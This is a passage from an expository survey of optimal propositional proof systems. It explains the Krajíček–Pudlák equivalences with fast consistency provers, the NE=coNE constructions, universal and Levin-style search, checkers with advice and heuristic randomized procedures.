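2. Take any checker, such as truth tables, and add one rule: a special marker followed by n ones counts as a proof of τ_S(n). The result is a checker Q, in which τ_S(n) has a proof of about n symbols.
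3. P simulates Q, since P is optimal. So τ_S(n) has a P-proof d_n of length polynomial in n.
4. S(P) proves by computation that P accepts d_n, obtains Taut(τ_S(n)) from its soundness axiom, and derives Con_S(n). The whole proof has length polynomial in n.

The rule in step 2 is allowed if S is consistent, even though a row of ones gives no reason to believe anything. The Cook–Reckhow definition requires only that everything Q accepts is a tautology, which is true for any consistent S, whether or not anyone can prove S consistent. An optimal checker has to match every such Q, although no program can tell in general which theories are consistent.

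The argument does not require S(P) to prove that P is optimal. It also gives no way to find the proofs d_n, a point Monroe (2026) stresses in *Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints*.

Joosten (2006), in *Propositional proof systems and fast consistency provers*, calls a theory with the property in statement (1) a "fast consistency prover" and argues that it is hard to believe one exists. S could be set theory with an axiom saying that some very large infinite set exists. S(P) consists of weak arithmetic and an assumption about propositional logic, which seem to have little to do with such sets, so one would not expect S(P) to improve on the trivial proof of Con_S(n). Yet no one can rule this out, and it is unknown whether even Robinson arithmetic, a much simpler theory, is a fast consistency prover.

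### From the theory to an optimal checker

For the converse, suppose T has short proofs of Con_S(n) for every consistent S. We can assume that T contains S^1_2, since adding true axioms to T does no harm. We claim that P(T) is optimal.

Let Q be any checker and let w be a Q-proof of a formula A. For convenience, suppose w is at least as long as A. We apply the hypothesis to the theory S(Q), which is consistent because Q is sound.

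1. S(Q) has a proof of Taut(A), obtained by verifying that Q accepts w and applying the soundness axiom.
2. T can check this S(Q)-proof by computation, so T proves that S(Q) proves Taut(A).
3. T also proves that if A were not a tautology, S(Q) would have a short proof of "not Taut(A)". Some assignment would falsify A, and S(Q) could evaluate A under that assignment.
4. Steps 2 and 3 together give a T-proof that if A were not a tautology, S(Q) would contain a contradiction of at most a certain length k, polynomial in the length of w.
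5. By hypothesis, T has a short proof of Con_S(Q)(k), that is, of the sentence that S(Q) has no contradiction of length at most k.
6. So T proves Taut(A), and this T-proof is a P(T)-proof of A.

The pigeonhole formula for ten holes, for example, has roughly 10,000 symbols when written out in full. Suppose some checker Q has a proof of it with 100,000 symbols. Suppose also, for illustration, that verifying a string or refuting a false formula takes the square of its length, and that T's proofs of Con_S(Q)(k) have length k². Krajíček and Pudlák allow a factor of 10 for joining a proof and a refutation into a contradiction.

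| Stage | General length | Ten-hole formula |
|---|---|---|
| The formula A | a | 10^4 |
| The Q-proof w | m | 10^5 |
| S(Q)'s proof of Taut(A) | m² | 10^10 |
| T's proof that this S(Q)-proof exists | m^4 | 10^20 |
| S(Q)'s refutation of Taut(A), if A were false | a² | 10^8 |
| The resulting contradiction in S(Q) | k = 10(m² + a²) | about 10^11 |
| T's proof that S(Q) has no contradiction of that length | k² | about 10^22 |
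| T's complete proof of Taut(A) | about 100m^4 | about 10^22 |

A truth table for the same formula has about 10^33 rows. Most of the final length comes from the finite consistency proof, so the polynomial in statement (1) largely determines how efficient the optimal checker is. A different Q gives a different theory S(Q), and the polynomial that the hypothesis guarantees for it may be much worse.

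Unlike the soundness lemma, this argument works even if T cannot prove Q sound. For each proof w, T needs only a proof that S(Q) has no contradiction up to one particular length, and T has a separate proof for each length.

### Which theories and which formulas are hard

If no optimal checker exists, then for every theory T there is a consistent theory S such that T has no polynomially long proofs of Con_S(n). The 1989 theorem does not identify such an S. Monroe describes one family of theories that would supply such an S for every T whose axioms and theorems are all true.

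The family uses the Busy Beaver numbers. BB(k) is the largest number of steps a k-state Turing machine can take before halting when started on a blank tape. Let B_k be S^1_2 together with an axiom that 2^x exists for every x and an axiom giving the correct value of BB(k). No program can compute BB(k) for all k, but each BB(k) is a definite number, so each B_k is a definite theory. Monroe proves that no optimal checker exists if and only if every such T lacks polynomially long proofs of the finite consistency of B_k once k is large enough.

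To see why B_k is hard, suppose T lacks short proofs that S has no short contradictions. Some machine searches through all strings for an S-proof of a contradiction and halts if it finds one. Once k is at least the number of states of this machine, B_k proves that S is consistent, because the machine has not halted after BB(k) steps and so never will. Any contradiction in S would therefore yield a contradiction in B_k that is only polynomially longer. So if T had short proofs that B_k has no short contradictions, it would have them for S as well.

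Statements (4) and (5) concern sparse sets of formulas. The proof that S(P) has short consistency proofs did not use the full optimality of P. It needed short P-proofs only of the formulas τ_S(n). For any given S, there is one such formula for each n, so they form a sparse set decidable in polynomial time. Statement (4) is therefore enough to imply statement (1). This is surprising at first, because the number of tautologies of length at most n grows exponentially, and statement (4) applies to only polynomially many of them at a time.

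The remaining implications are short:

- An optimal P has short proofs for any NP set X of tautologies. To show this, add to some checker the rule that a certificate for "A is in X" counts as a proof of A. P simulates the result. So (2) implies (3).
- To derive (5) from (3), translate a coNP set L into propositional logic by a polynomial-time function F, so that w is in L exactly when F(w) is a tautology. The machine M computes F(w), guesses a P-proof of it and checks the guess. If X is a subset of L in P, the formulas F(w) with w in X form an NP set, because w itself serves as the certificate. By (3) they have short P-proofs, and M is fast on X.
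- To derive (4) from (5), apply (5) to TAUT itself and treat the accepting runs of M as proofs.

Since (4) implies (1) and (1) implies (2), the cycle of implications is complete. Statement (5) refers only to machines, not to theories or formulas, which is why Krajíček and Pudlák chose it when they constructed an oracle relative to which no optimal system exists.

Suppose a checker P is at least as strong as extended Frege but does not simulate a checker Q. In his lecture notes, Krajíček identifies a sequence of formulas that has no polynomially long proofs in P. For each n, the sequence contains a formula of size polynomial in n which expresses that Q is sound for proofs of length at most n. Extended Frege with all of these formulas as extra axioms p-simulates Q, so if P had polynomially long proofs of them, P would simulate Q too.

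An even more restricted class of formulas suffices, namely the translations of true statements about strings in which quantifiers range only over numbers up to some bound. The translation for a given n has a variable for each bit of the strings and replaces "for all y up to n" with an "and" of n + 1 cases. Stephen Cook observed that an optimal system exists exactly when some checker has polynomially long proofs of the translations of every true statement of this kind. Razafindrakoto (2012) worked out the proof in detail in *Optimal Proof Systems and Uniform Systems*.

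Joosten suggests a possible reason why researchers have found no strong lower bounds on proof length in ordinary propositional calculus. Suppose an optimal checker exists but NP and coNP differ. Then every checker needs long proofs for some tautologies, but the optimal one has short proofs of any family of tautologies that a program can recognize in polynomial time, including every family as regular as the pigeonhole formulas. Researchers usually look for lower bounds on such families.

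### Why NE = coNE would give an optimal checker

Statement (1) follows if NE = coNE. Krajíček and Pudlák refer to Pudlák's 1986 paper for the proof. Messner and Torán (1997) built the optimal checker directly in *Optimal proof systems for Propositional Logic and complete sets*. The simplest case of their method goes as follows.

Number all programs, and for each program i and each n consider the claim

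C(i, n): whenever program i reads a string of length at most n and halts within n steps, its output is a tautology.

If C(i, n) is false, a counterexample consists of an input, the record of the run and an assignment that falsifies the output. Its length is polynomial in n. But the claim itself is short, since n in binary has only about log n digits (20 for n = 1,000,000). Counterexamples are therefore exponentially long relative to the claim, so the set of true claims is in coNE.

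If NE = coNE, true claims also have certificates of exponential length, which for a fixed program i is polynomial in n. In a new checker P, a proof of A consists of a program number i, a string of n zeros, a certificate for C(i, n), and a string w of length at most n on which program i outputs A within n steps. The n zeros make the proof long enough for P to run program i in polynomial time. P is sound because C(i, n) is true whenever it has a certificate.

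P is also optimal. Let Q be any checker in the function form of the Cook–Reckhow definition, and suppose program i computes Q in at most m^k steps on inputs of length m ≥ 2. If w is a Q-proof of length m and n = m^k, then the claim C(i, n) is true because Q is sound, so it has a certificate of length polynomial in m. Adding this certificate and the zeros to w gives a P-proof of length polynomial in m.

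If E = NE, then for any fixed i, a program can decide in time polynomial in n whether C(i, n) is true. The record of its run can replace the certificate. A program can then write down the whole P-proof from w in polynomial time, so P is p-optimal.

Messner and Torán weakened both hypotheses by making the claims even shorter. They need claims only for n = 2^(2^j), which gives the values 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on. Each value is the square of the one before, so rounding n up to the next one at most squares it, and the proofs stay polynomial. To specify n, you then write down only j, which is log log n (4 when n is 65,536).

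Let EE and NEE be defined like E and NE but with time 2^(c·2^n) in place of 2^(cn), and let coNEE contain the complements of the problems in NEE. If NEE = coNEE, a claim written as j zeros, a one and i zeros has a certificate of length at most 2^(c·2^(i+j+1)). Since n = 2^(2^j), this bound equals n^(c·2^(i+1)). The exponent depends on the program i but not on n, which the definition of simulation permits. For program 10, the certificate may have length n^2,048 even with c = 1.

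An optimal proof system exists if NEE = coNEE, and a p-optimal one exists if EE = NEE. Beyersdorff and Sadowski credit these conditions to Köbler, Messner and Torán, in *Optimal proof systems imply complete sets for promise classes*. They are weaker than the earlier ones because NE = coNE implies NEE = coNEE, and E = NE implies EE = NEE, but no one has proved either converse.

Messner and Torán's conditions are weaker still, because the proof applies the hypothesis only to one very simple set of strings. An optimal system exists if coNP contains every NP set that consists of strings of zeros and has at most (log log n)² members of length up to n. Such a set has at most 18 members of length up to a million. A proof that no optimal system exists would therefore also prove that some NP set of this kind is outside coNP.

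### One polynomial for all theories

Since NP = coNP implies NE = coNE, it also implies that a fast consistency prover exists. No one knows whether the converse holds. Joosten found a stronger version of this property that is equivalent to NP = coNP.

An ordinary fast consistency prover T may need a different polynomial for each theory S to bound the length of its proofs of Con_S(n). Joosten's "unlikely fast consistency prover" must use the same polynomial p for every S, but its proof of Con_S(n) may have length p(n^l) if a program recognizes the axioms of S in time proportional to n^l.

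Suppose T is an unlikely fast consistency prover. For each formula A, consider the theory S^1_2 + Taut(A), which adds to S^1_2 the axiom that A is a tautology. If A is not a tautology, this theory contains a contradiction whose length is polynomial in |A|, because S^1_2 can evaluate A under a falsifying assignment. T can prove this implication for all formulas with a single proof. To prove that a particular A is a tautology, T therefore only needs to prove that S^1_2 + Taut(A) has no contradiction of that length.

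If A is a tautology, the theory is consistent and T has such a proof. Recognizing the axioms takes essentially the same time for every A, so l stays fixed and a single polynomial bounds the length of all these proofs. Every tautology A therefore has a P(T)-proof of length polynomial in |A|, which means that P(T) is polynomially bounded and NP = coNP.

This argument fails for an ordinary fast consistency prover. Each formula A has its own theory and therefore its own polynomial, so the argument gives no single polynomial bound that holds for all formulas.

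Conversely, if NP = coNP, there is a polynomially bounded checker P. Each formula τ_S(n) then has a P-proof of length polynomial in the length of the formula, with the same polynomial for every S, so S(P) is an unlikely fast consistency prover. Krajíček and Pudlák had already noted that NP = coNP gives a theory with one polynomial bound in n and the size of S.

Joosten also considers theories whose axioms a program can list but perhaps not recognize. No fast consistency prover exists for these theories. Given a true theory T, Joosten makes every theorem of T an axiom of a new theory S, and adds axioms stating that whatever T proves is true. A theorem that has only enormous proofs in T has a one-line proof in S. Joosten then uses a self-referential sentence to conclude that the lengths of T's proofs of Con_S(n) grow faster than any computable function.

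The same construction cannot work in full for theories whose axioms a program can recognize in polynomial time, because the trivial proof of Con_S(n) then takes only 2^(O(n)) symbols. Settling whether an optimal checker exists would require a lower bound between polynomial and exponential.

### A finitistic form of Hilbert's program

In the 1920s David Hilbert proposed formalizing mathematics in axiomatic theories and then proving these theories consistent by elementary reasoning about finite objects, which even a sceptic about infinite sets would accept. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out the original form of this proposal, since a theory that formalizes such elementary reasoning cannot prove even its own consistency, let alone that of set theory.

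Finite consistency statements allow a more modest aim, because mathematicians only write proofs of limited length. If a trusted elementary theory T proved that ZFC has no proof of a contradiction with at most, say, 10^15 symbols, that would justify using ZFC for any proof that anyone is likely to write. According to Monroe, Georg Kreisel reported that Gödel suggested returning to Hilbert's program by considering the lengths of such proofs.

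Krajíček and Pudlák remark that a positive answer to statement (1) could realize Hilbert's program in this modified sense, if T is a reasonable theory, such as a fragment of Peano arithmetic, and the polynomial is small. If p(n) = n, the consistency proof for ZFC up to 10^15 symbols has 10^15 symbols, but if p(n) = n^10, it has 10^150, which nobody could write down. The choice of T matters because the theory produced in the proof of the theorem, S(P), contains the axiom that P is sound, so someone who does not already trust P has no reason to trust consistency proofs in S(P).

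Krajíček and Pudlák conjectured that statement (1) is false and the modified program impossible. *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (Pudlák 2016) relates this conjecture to Gödel's theorem. Pudlák argues that the theorem matters because it implies that no theory can prove the consistency of all other consistent theories. He does not think the important part is that a theory cannot prove its own consistency, since such a proof would be worthless to anyone who doubted the theory. If there is no optimal checker, then no theory has polynomially long proofs of the finite consistency of all other consistent theories. Pudlák would call a proof of this the finite Gödel theorem.

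Even if statement (1) is true, it guarantees only that short consistency proofs exist. To carry out the modified program, someone would also have to find them.

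## 1989–2011: Running all algorithms at once, and not knowing which checkers are sound

The obvious way to build an optimal checker is to build one, U, that accepts the proofs of all the others. A U-proof of a formula A consists of the code of a program Q, a string w and a row of t zeros. U runs Q on w and A for at most t steps and accepts if Q accepts. The zeros make the proof at least as long as the run, so U takes only polynomial time. Adding the code of Q and enough zeros turns any Q-proof into a U-proof, so U would p-simulate every checker.

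But Q can be any program, including one that accepts everything, and then U accepts a proof of "p and not p". U would have to accept only sound programs, but no program can decide which programs are sound. Take any program M. Let Q_M accept truth tables, and let it also accept a row of t zeros as a proof of "p and not p" if M halts within t steps. Q_M is sound exactly when M never halts. A test for soundness would therefore solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable in 1936.

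One remedy is to require every U-proof to contain a proof that Q is sound, written in a consistent theory T such as ZFC. U is then sound, because if Q made an error, T could verify it by computation, which would contradict the proof of soundness. But the four steps of the soundness lemma turn each of these U-proofs into a T-proof of Taut(A), so P(T) p-simulates the repaired U, which is therefore no improvement on P(T). Chen, Flum and Müller describe a similar limit for algorithms. Given a theory T, one can compute an algorithm that is as fast as any algorithm T proves to decide a given problem. Proving that the new algorithm decides the problem requires the full strength of T + Con(T), since an inconsistent T would also prove wrong algorithms correct.

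To accept one formula safely, however, U needs only a guarantee that Q makes no error on inputs of a certain size, not that Q is fully sound. The results below differ in where this guarantee comes from.

### Statements (6) to (9)

The 1989 theorem of Krajíček and Pudlák includes four statements about finding proofs as well as about their length.

(6) There is a theory T with finitely many axioms, all true of the natural numbers, such that for every consistent theory S with finitely many axioms, a program can quickly write proofs in T of the finite consistency of S.

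∃T ∀S ∃M ∃p ∀n: M writes a T-proof of Con_S(n) within p(n) steps

(7) A p-optimal checker exists.

∃P ∀Q: P p-simulates Q

(8) Some algorithm M that decides TAUT is optimal on tautologies. Here M′ stands for any other algorithm that decides TAUT.

∃M ∀M′ ∃p ∀A ∈ TAUT: time of M on A ≤ p(|A|, time of M′ on A)

(9) Every coNP set has an algorithm that decides it and is optimal, in the same sense, on the members of the set.

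Statement (8) restricts the running time of M only on tautologies, but the requirement there is strong. For example, a program can recognize the pigeonhole formulas by their shape and accept them in polynomial time, so an optimal algorithm must also accept them in polynomial time. Chen and Flum state the general fact as a lemma in *On Optimal Inverters*. If a polynomial-time program recognizes a set X of tautologies, then any optimal algorithm runs in polynomial time on X. Otherwise, running the recognizer for X alongside the algorithm would give an algorithm that is more than polynomially faster on X.

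The four statements are equivalent, and most of the proof follows the arguments for optimal checkers.

- (7) implies (6). An optimal P has short proofs d_n of the formulas τ_S(n), and the theory S(P) turns them into proofs of Con_S(n). If P is p-optimal, a program can compute d_n by translating a row of n ones from the checker Q that accepts it.
- (6) implies (7). In the proof that P(T) is optimal, the only step without a construction was T's short proof that S(Q) has no contradiction up to a certain length. Statement (6) supplies a program that writes it.
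- (9) implies (8), because TAUT is in coNP.
- (8) implies (6). A program can recognize the formulas τ_S(n) in polynomial time, so by the lemma an optimal algorithm M accepts them in polynomial time. Let P be the checker whose proofs are the accepting runs of M. Running M on τ_S(n) gives a P-proof, and S(P) derives Con_S(n) from it.

It remains to derive (9) from (6), which requires an algorithm that competes with every other algorithm without knowing which of them are correct.

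### The machine of 1989

The construction is easiest to follow for TAUT. Number all programs and let program 0 be the truth-table method. For each i, let S_i be a weak true theory together with the axiom that program i accepts only tautologies. If program i is correct, S_i is true and therefore consistent. If program i ever accepts a non-tautology, S_i is inconsistent.

Given a formula A with n symbols, the machine M works in rounds. In round m it does the following.

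1. It runs each of the programs 0 to n for one more step on A.
2. It runs each of the same programs for one more step on each of the inputs 1, 2, …, m. Some of these runs may produce consistency proofs.
3. It checks whether some program i has accepted A, say after j steps, while some program k has written a T-proof of Con_{S_i}(l) for l = 10(p(n) + q(j, i, n)). If so, M accepts A.

If program 0 completes its truth table first, M gives the answer from the table.

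In the formula for l, q(j, i, n) bounds the length of the proof of Taut(A) that S_i derives from the accepting run and its extra axiom. If A is false, p(n) bounds the length of S_i's refutation of Taut(A). The factor 10 has the same purpose as in the proof that P(T) is optimal.

Suppose program i wrongly accepts A after j steps. Then S_i has both the proof and the refutation, so it has a contradiction of length at most l. T proves only true sentences, so it does not prove Con_{S_i}(l), and program i never causes M to accept A.

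M needs only the absence of contradictions up to length l, so it does not determine whether program i is correct in general. Even a program that makes its first mistake on enormous formulas may help with small ones.

To see that M is optimal, let program i be any algorithm that decides TAUT. By statement (6), some program k writes T-proofs of Con_{S_i}(l) in time r(l), for some polynomial r. When n is at least as large as both i and k, M runs both programs. If program i accepts A after j steps, M stops after a number of rounds polynomial in n and j. Round m takes time polynomial in n and m, so the total time is also polynomial in n and j. Only finitely many formulas have fewer than i or k symbols, so adding a constant to the time bound covers them.

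The polynomial can be very large. Suppose program i accepts a formula of 1,000 symbols after a million steps and, as in the earlier example, verifications square the length and T's consistency proofs square it again. Then l is about 10^13, and program k needs 10^26 steps to write its proof. M has to reach round 10^26, and since round m simulates about 1,000m steps, the total is about 5 × 10^54. A truth table for a formula with 300 variables has about 2 × 10^90 rows, so M would still be faster than checking every row, but neither method would be feasible.

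Anyone can write this machine down for a particular true theory T. It decides TAUT correctly whether or not statement (6) is true for T, because the truth table eventually finishes. Only its optimality depends on how quickly programs can find T's consistency proofs.

### Levin's search for answers that a program can check

Leonid Levin had already run all programs in parallel in 1973, for problems where checking an answer is easy. In Chen and Flum's formulation, F is any algorithm, and the task is to find some x with F(x) = y for a given y. For satisfiability, x is a formula together with an assignment, and F outputs the formula if the assignment satisfies it. Levin's procedure runs every program on y, computes F(x) for each string x that a program outputs, and stops if the result is y. Wrong programs can waste time but cause no errors, because their outputs fail the check.

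The simplest schedule gives each program one step per round and adds one new program each round. If program j needs t steps, including the check, the search ends within about (t + j)² steps. If program 100 needs a million steps, the limit is about 10^12 steps. Another schedule gives program 1 half of the total time, program 2 a quarter, and so on. The search then takes at most a constant times t, but the constant is about 2^(j+2), or 5 × 10^30 for program 100.

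It follows that P = NP if and only if Levin's procedure finds a satisfying assignment in polynomial time whenever one exists, a consequence Chen and Flum credit to Yuri Gurevich. So if P = NP, we already have a polynomial-time algorithm for satisfiable formulas, but proving that it runs in polynomial time would also prove P = NP.

Levin's procedure does not apply directly to TAUT, because an answer of "yes, this is a tautology" contains nothing to check. It does apply to the search for P-proofs, where P is a fixed checker. *Information in propositional proofs and algorithmic proof search* (Krajíček, 2021) defines a proof search algorithm as a pair (A, P), where the algorithm A finds P-proofs of tautologies. For each fixed P, Levin's procedure gives an algorithm that finds P-proofs at most polynomially more slowly than any other.

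This result compares only algorithms that output proofs for the same checker. The best search for resolution proofs needs exponential time on the pigeonhole formulas, because their shortest resolution proofs are exponentially long. But a search for Frege proofs can write down Buss's counting argument in polynomial time. Krajíček shows that some pair (A, P) of a search algorithm A and a checker P is optimal among all such pairs exactly when a p-optimal checker exists.

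Levin's method also gives a shorter proof that (7) implies (8). Suppose P is p-optimal and we search for P-proofs with Levin's procedure. Let M′ be any algorithm that decides TAUT. Its accepting runs are the proofs of some checker, and P p-simulates that checker. We can therefore find a P-proof of a tautology A by running M′ on A and translating the accepting run, which takes time polynomial in |A| and the running time of M′. Levin's search is at most polynomially slower, so it is optimal on tautologies. Running truth tables in parallel lets it also reject formulas that aren't tautologies.

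### Satisfiable formulas and other sets

According to *The SPARSE-Relativization Framework and Applications to Optimal Proof Systems*, in 1999 Zenon Sadowski extended the equivalence between p-optimal checkers and optimal algorithms to SAT, the set of satisfiable formulas. Jochen Messner extended it to every paddable set the same year. A set is paddable if one can attach any string w to any x in polynomial time, such that a program can recover both x and w from the result, and the result is in the set exactly when x is.

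For TAUT, one can attach w to a formula A by using "and" to join A to one tautology for each bit of w, such as "p or not p" for a 1 and "q or not q" for a 0. A[w] denotes the result.

Padding turns an optimal algorithm M directly into a p-optimal checker. A proof of A consists of a string w and an accepting run of M on A[w], the formula A padded with w. This is sound because A[w] is a tautology only if A is. Let Q be any checker, and take the set of all A[w] where w is a Q-proof of A. This set contains only tautologies, and a program can recognize it in polynomial time by running Q, so M runs in polynomial time on its members. To translate a Q-proof w of A, a program only has to write down the run of M on A[w].

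For SAT, an optimal checker is easy to find, since a satisfying assignment is a short proof that a formula is satisfiable. It is much less clear whether a p-optimal one exists. For every whole number x greater than 1, one can write a formula whose satisfying assignments encode the prime factors of x. Every such x has prime factors, so these formulas are all satisfiable, and a checker could recognize them by their shape and accept them without further proof. Translating its proofs into satisfying assignments would mean factoring x. If no polynomial-time algorithm can factor whole numbers, satisfying assignments are not a p-optimal proof system for SAT.

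Factoring also limits Levin's search. A program that only has to accept satisfiable formulas can accept the factoring formulas immediately, while Levin's search has to find an assignment first. Chen and Flum prove that Levin's search is not an optimal algorithm for accepting satisfiable formulas unless P equals NP ∩ coNP, the class of problems where both "yes" and "no" answers have short certificates. Levin's search has a weaker guarantee, which is that its time on a formula is polynomial in the longest time a competing algorithm takes on any satisfiable formula of the same or smaller length. The comparison has to include these other formulas because the usual way to turn a yes-or-no algorithm into a search fixes the variables one at a time, and some of the resulting formulas may be harder than the original.

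### A list that would repair the universal checker

The universal checker U fails because no program can list exactly the sound checkers. In 2007 Sadowski showed that, to get an optimal proof system, it would be enough to list a set's easy subsets, meaning those that a polynomial-time algorithm can recognize. He proved several versions of the claim that if any one of these exists, so do the other two: a program that lists the easy subsets, an optimal proof system, and an optimal algorithm for accepting the set.

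A p-optimal checker for TAUT can be built from a list of algorithms for the easy sets of tautologies. Suppose a program lists polynomial-time algorithms N_1, N_2 and so on, each of which accepts only tautologies, and suppose that for every easy set of tautologies, some N_i accepts exactly that set. Let a proof of A consist of a number i, a string w, an accepting run of N_i on A[w], and the program's computation up to the point where it lists N_i. This checker is sound because every N_i accepts only tautologies. It p-simulates every checker Q because the formulas A[w] in which w is a Q-proof of A form an easy set of tautologies, so some N_i accepts exactly that set.

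Conversely, suppose M is an optimal algorithm. For every polynomial-time algorithm N and every number k, we list the algorithm that accepts a formula x if N accepts x and M accepts x within |x|^k + k steps. Every algorithm on the list accepts only tautologies, because M does. If N recognizes an easy set of tautologies, then M runs in polynomial time on that set, so for some k the algorithm listed for N and k accepts the same formulas as N.

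The halting problem does not rule out such a list. Many programs recognize the same easy set, and the list can leave out any whose soundness is hard to establish, as long as it includes one of the others.

### One bit of advice

If statement (6) is false, no theory can supply all the consistency proofs that the machine of 1989 needs. In *Consequences of the Provability of NP ⊆ P/poly* (2007), Cook and Krajíček considered checkers that get the missing information from outside. A checker with one bit of advice may look up bit m of an infinite table when it reads a proof of m symbols. The table need not be computable. All proofs of the same length share a bit, so the table cannot contain a separate verdict on each proof.

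Cook and Krajíček proved that one bit of advice is enough for a checker that p-simulates every ordinary checker. Their idea was to let the length of a proof determine which program it uses. A standard way to code two numbers n and i as one is

⟨n, i⟩ = (n + i)(n + i + 1)/2 + i.

Different pairs give different codes. Suppose someone wants to run program 3 on a string w with 5 symbols. Since ⟨5, 3⟩ = 36 + 3 = 39, they add 34 zeros to w to make its length 39. The checker counts the symbols and recovers 5 and 3. Bit 39 of the table is 1 if program 3 outputs only tautologies on inputs of 5 symbols, and 0 otherwise. If the bit is 1, the checker runs program 3 on w and gives its output. Otherwise, it outputs a fixed tautology. A proof with 40 symbols refers to program 4 on inputs of 4 symbols, because ⟨4, 4⟩ = 40.

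The checker also needs enough time to run the program. Cook and Krajíček number the programs so that program i takes at most n^i steps on inputs of length n, which is 125 steps in this example. They then lengthen the proof to allow for these steps. One way to do this is to encode the number of steps in the length as well. The complete proof then has ⟨39, 125⟩ = 13,655 symbols, of which the first five are w. For any fixed program, the length of the new proof is polynomial in the length of w.

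If Q is an ordinary checker, it never makes an error, so every bit that refers to it is 1. A program can translate a Q-proof just by adding the right number of zeros. It needs neither the advice nor a proof that Q is sound.

In principle anyone could compute the table. For bit 13,655, this would mean running program 3 for 125 steps on each of the 32 strings of 5 binary symbols and testing every output with a truth table. For strings of 1,000 symbols, it would take 2^1,000 runs. A bit of 0 has a short certificate, as a false claim C(i, n) does in Messner and Torán's construction, but in general no one knows of a short certificate for a bit of 1. Messner and Torán got the missing certificates by assuming that NE = coNE, and this checker uses the advice instead. If E = NE, a program could compute each bit in time polynomial in the length of the proof, and the checker would need no advice.

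The full theorem also covers competing checkers with advice of their own, as long as the advice is at most about log n bits for proofs of length n. The new proof includes a row of ones, and the number of ones, written in binary, is the competing checker's advice. Twenty bits of advice require at most about a million ones, and c·log n bits require at most n^c.

In *Proof Systems that Take Advice* (2011), Beyersdorff, Köbler and Müller extended the theorem from TAUT to every set of strings, including sets that have no ordinary proof system because no program can list their members. With advice, even these sets have a trivial proof system. Each string x is treated as a number, and its proof is a row of that many ones. The advice for that length records whether x is in the set, so the checker only has to look up the answer.

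For TAUT the advice can be much simpler. Beyersdorff and colleagues show that the checker does not need the table if it can query an NP set that has only polynomially many members up to each length. For the construction above, this set would contain the lengths whose bit is 0. They acknowledge that checkers with advice are not a practical way to verify proofs, since someone would still have to answer the queries.

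The optimal checker's advice bit depends on the length of the proof, which can be increased to encode any program. If the bit may depend only on the length of the formula, all proofs of formulas with n symbols share the same bit, whichever programs they use. No one has found an optimal checker of this kind, and Beyersdorff and colleagues think current techniques are unlikely to give one.

They also prove that if such advice never shortens proofs, then an optimal checker without advice exists. Let X be any coNP set of strings of ones. There is only one string of ones of each length, so one bit of advice per length can record whether that string is in X, and each string in X can then serve as its own proof. If a checker without advice can match these short proofs, X is in NP. If this is true for every such X, then NE = coNE, which implies that an optimal checker exists. A proof that no optimal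 checker exists would therefore show that one bit of advice can make proofs much shorter.

A checker that is optimal with advice may still need long proofs. If the optimal checker with one bit of advice had polynomial-length proofs of all tautologies, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to a class not far above NP. Most researchers believe that this hierarchy, a sequence of classes that starts with P and NP, is infinite.

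### Accepting a few false formulas

One can test a program on random examples instead of relying on proofs or advice. In *On Optimal Heuristic Randomized Semidecision Procedures, with Application to Proof Complexity*, Hirsch and Itsykson (2009) used such tests to construct an optimal algorithm that may accept a formula that is not a tautology. Hirsch, Itsykson and colleagues (2010) gave a simpler version in *On optimal heuristic randomized semidecision procedures, with applications to proof complexity and cryptography*.

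The definition begins with a sampler, a fast randomized program that produces formulas of a given length n that are not tautologies. For example, it can first choose an assignment at random and then choose random parts for a formula that this assignment falsifies. The sampler determines a probability distribution D_n on the non-tautologies of length n. An algorithm also receives a number d, which sets the permitted error. The algorithms may use random choices, and Hirsch and colleagues require three things of them:

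- The algorithm either accepts or runs forever.
- It accepts every tautology, for every d.
- A formula drawn from D_n has probability less than 1/d of being one that the algorithm accepts with probability 1/8 or more.

The last condition permits two kinds of error. On most false formulas, the algorithm may occasionally accept because of unlucky random choices, but repeated runs can make this very rare. On a small set of bad formulas, it may accept every time, but the sampler must produce these with probability less than 1/d.

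The optimal procedure follows the same plan as the 1989 machine but uses a statistical test instead of a consistency proof. Suppose A has 100 symbols and d is 10. The procedure runs the first 50 programs on A, giving each the much stricter error limit 1/4,000, and runs the truth-table method alongside them. If a program accepts A after T steps, the procedure draws 2 × 10^9 false formulas of 100 symbols and runs the program on each for at most T steps. If the program accepts more than one in 2,000 of them, the procedure discards it; otherwise, the procedure accepts A.

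A program that accepts more than one in 1,000 of the false formulas within T steps passes this test with probability below 10^−400. So each program adds less than 1/500 to the probability that the procedure accepts a random false formula. For 50 programs, the total is less than 1/10, the limit set by d. A correct program with the stricter error limit almost always passes. No test run takes longer than T steps, so the whole test takes time polynomial in T, n and d.

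The procedure is therefore optimal among all algorithms that satisfy the three conditions. On every tautology, its median running time is at most polynomially longer than that of any competitor, if the competitor may run with a somewhat different error limit. Since an algorithm that never errs also satisfies the conditions, the procedure matches every correct algorithm for TAUT in the same sense. This applies only to sufficiently long formulas, since program 1,000, for example, does not take part until A has 2,000 symbols. The first version of the procedure added programs far more slowly. It ran only log\* n of them, where log\* n is the number of times one must take the logarithm of n to reach 1, so it ran at most four programs on formulas of up to 65,536 symbols.

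The speed guarantee covers every tautology, but the error guarantee depends on the sampler. If the sampler rarely or never produces a certain false formula, the procedure may accept that formula every time. The sampled formulas may also differ greatly from those that arise in practice, and someone looking for false formulas that the procedure accepts need not draw them from D_n. Changing the sampler changes the procedure and which false formulas it accepts.

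A sampler that can produce every false formula does not solve this problem. Such a sampler could draw a random string of n binary symbols and a random assignment, and output the string if the assignment falsifies it. It would then output each false formula with probability at least about 4^−n. Setting d to 4^n or more would exclude all bad formulas, but the number of samples grows like n³d³, so the test would take exponential time.

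Whether these procedures are interesting depends on cryptography. An algorithm that satisfied the three conditions and always ran in polynomial time would be trivially optimal. Hirsch and colleagues prove that some coNP set and sampler have no such algorithm exactly when there exists a certain kind of one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to invert, at least for infinitely many input lengths.

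Pseudorandom generators show the connection. These programs stretch a short random seed into a longer string that no fast test can tell from a truly random one. Let the set contain all strings that the generator never outputs, and let the sampler run the generator on a random seed. A fast algorithm satisfying the conditions would accept nearly all random strings but very few of the generator's outputs, and so would tell the two apart.

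For proofs, Hirsch and colleagues obtain a more limited result, a system that is optimal only among randomized checkers for which a program can find proofs efficiently, possibly after translating them into another such checker. When no errors are allowed, a p-optimal checker exists exactly when an optimal algorithm does, but they could not prove a similar equivalence when errors are allowed. One difficulty is that randomly testing an algorithm only requires running it on each false formula, whereas testing a checker would require determining whether any string counts as a proof of that formula.

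## 1994–2017: What a best checker would imply for complexity classes, and problems that provably have none

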